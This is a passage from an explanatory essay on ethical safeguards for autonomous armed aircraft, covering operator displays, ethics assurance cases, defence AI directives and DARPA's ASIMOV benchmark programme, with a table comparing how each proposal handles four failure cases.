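If recognition software keeps learning after it is tested, the old test results are no longer valid, even with a monitor in place, and two initially identical aircraft may come to behave differently. The guide therefore recommends that operators be able to switch learning off, and that new behaviour not affect safety until someone has validated it. The software may still save what it has learned for engineers to examine later.

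### What the operator sees

When a person makes the decision, the design of the screen affects how they make it. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, warned in *Creating Moral Buffers in Weapon Control Interface Design* (2004) that an interface can morally distance people from the deaths they cause. Sparrow describes two ways this happens. Operators may never have met anyone from the country they are attacking, and automation lets them tell themselves that the machine decided.

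Some of the equipment may encourage this. Sparrow cites press reports that manufacturers modelled the controls of unmanned systems on game consoles because young recruits already knew how to use them. A trainer of Predator pilots said instructors had to impress on them that "they're killing people". But a familiar controller also makes operators less likely to press the wrong button, which matters to the farmer too.

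Sparrow wants the display to show whatever is relevant to the decision, including who the target is, what they have been doing and what they seem to intend. He also wants the system's sensors to show operators what happens to people after the missile hits. For the six tanks, that could mean keeping the camera on the wreck for a few minutes. This would also help reveal mistakes that might otherwise be recorded as destroyed tanks.

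Sparrow thinks vivid displays will probably increase operators' distress, because operators watch people die and then drive home to their families. He bases this partly on journalists' accounts and admits that his remarks are speculative. Canning and Dabringer mention later Air Force reports suggesting that the effects might be less serious than people had assumed. Asaro, whose work they also describe, suggests that operators may need to feel some stress and sympathy to decide well.

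An armed service can protect its operators by limiting how many strikes each person carries out and having a second person study the wreckage in detail, but it shouldn't hide the results of their decisions from them. Sparrow suggests moving operators closer to the war so that they know something about the people there, though he adds that this would achieve nothing if they never left the base. He also wants unmanned ground vehicles to carry loudspeakers and less-lethal weapons, because an operator whose only tool is a missile has few ways to resolve a doubt.

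A better display doesn't guarantee a better decision. The Kabul crews had hours of video and still misread it. Displays also can't help once the link has failed, because the monitor then has to do what it can without the operator.

### Arguing the case in writing

Safety engineers often write an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks this claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence such as test results. Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli, John McDermid and Marten Kaas, of the University of York, extended the method to ethics in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (2023).

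The writers' top claim is that using the system for a given purpose in a given setting is ethically acceptable. To support it, they must show that the system brings benefits, doesn't cause unacceptable harm, and respects people's control over their own lives. They must then show that the benefits and remaining risks are distributed fairly among everyone affected. The York team's example is a self-driving taxi service, whose passengers get the benefit while pedestrians share the risk.

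Fairness would be the hardest question to answer for the armed aircraft. Friendly troops get most of the benefit, while the farmer bears some of the risk. Under Military Standard 882E, an official can accept that risk without comparing it with the benefit to the troops. An ethics case would require the programme office to explain in writing why the arrangement is fair to the farmer, and a critic could challenge that specific part of the argument. There may be no good answer for some uses of the aircraft, such as attacks near a busy market.

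People may write the argument to get approval rather than to find out whether it is true. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a crewed surveillance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the work on it had been careless from start to finish because those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. They had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. An ethics case could go wrong in the same way, and more easily, because no fire would expose a false claim about fairness. Someone outside the programme, with the power to reject the argument, has to read it.

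Several governments have written their own methods. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), by Kate Devitt and colleagues for Australia's defence science agency, groups ethical questions under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. It offers a checklist, a matrix listing ethical risks and who must deal with each, and a fuller legal and ethical plan for large programmes. It came out of a workshop and was not official policy, so a programme office could ignore it. Under a related proposal, *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), "advance control directives" would settle responsibility before a weapon is used in action, once the people in charge had learned from exercises and trials what it can do.

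Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024 as a directive to its own staff. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI. This gives engineers someone to tell if they are worried about a system, but the ministry both writes the rules and judges whether it has followed them.

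The United States adopted five ethical principles for military AI in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" is the most useful to an engineer because it calls for people to be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 applies the principles to weapons, and since no later version is public, they still formally apply. Their political support is weaker, and Hegseth rejected "utopian idealism" about responsible AI in a strategy memo in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office's survey that October suggests that some programmes weren't following such guidance closely.

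Some writers would replace human control over each attack with checks before use. An article in Technology and Society, for example, argues for "meaningful human certification" of autonomous weapons. Certification makes sense for the recognition software, because nobody can judge its error rate in the last 20 seconds before an attack. But it can't account for last-minute changes at the target, such as the arrival of a bus.

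### Measuring ethical difficulty

A written argument needs evidence, and there is little so far about how weapons behave in morally difficult situations. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) to produce some. In December 2024 the agency named seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin, RTX and the University of New South Wales. They are to build simulated scenarios rather than weapons, measure how ethically difficult each scenario is, and develop benchmarks for how ready an autonomous system is to handle it.

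For the armed aircraft, an easy scenario might show six tanks in an empty desert. A harder one could add dust and a harvester, and a still harder one could put a bus beside the third tank or show a crew climbing out with their hands half raised. Testers could then see how hard a scenario must be before the software starts to fail, which an average score would hide. If a program gets 990 of 1,000 easy scenarios right but only 10 of 20 hard ones, its overall score is 98 per cent, even though it gets half of the scenarios that matter most wrong.

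The harvester scene has a correct answer, so testers can score it like any other test of recognition. But experienced military lawyers may disagree about whether firing at the tank beside the bus would be proportionate. A benchmark that counts one lawyer's view as correct would measure agreement with that lawyer. It would be more honest to show each scene to several lawyers and report how often they disagree. If a scene divides them, the weapon should hand the decision back to a human.

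DARPA's announcement described the plan but gave no results, so it is not evidence that any weapon can handle such scenes. Contractors may also train their software on scenarios like those in the benchmark, which would raise its score without making it much better at anything else. An independent tester could reduce this risk by keeping some scenarios secret.

The table applies each proposal to four failures of the armed aircraft.

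| Proposal | Software takes a harvester for a tank | Bus beside a real tank | Approval has expired | Operator approved the wrong vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only weapons | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it if they look like weapons |
| Ethical governor | Catches it only if the software is unsure | Catches it if the sensors recognise the bus | Catches it if someone has written the rule | Catches it if its own sensors disagree |
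| Run-time monitor | Catches it only outside the marked area or after the software loses track | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| Better display | May catch it while the link works | May catch it while the link works | Catches it if the screen shows the picture's age and the link works | May catch it if the picture is recent |
| Ethics assurance case | Can expose a high error rate before use | Can expose a missing safeguard before use | Can expose a missing time limit before use | Can expose poor checks before use |
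| ASIMOV-style benchmark | Measures how often it happens in simulation | Measures how the software responds in simulation | Measures it if testers include the case | Measures it only if operators take part |
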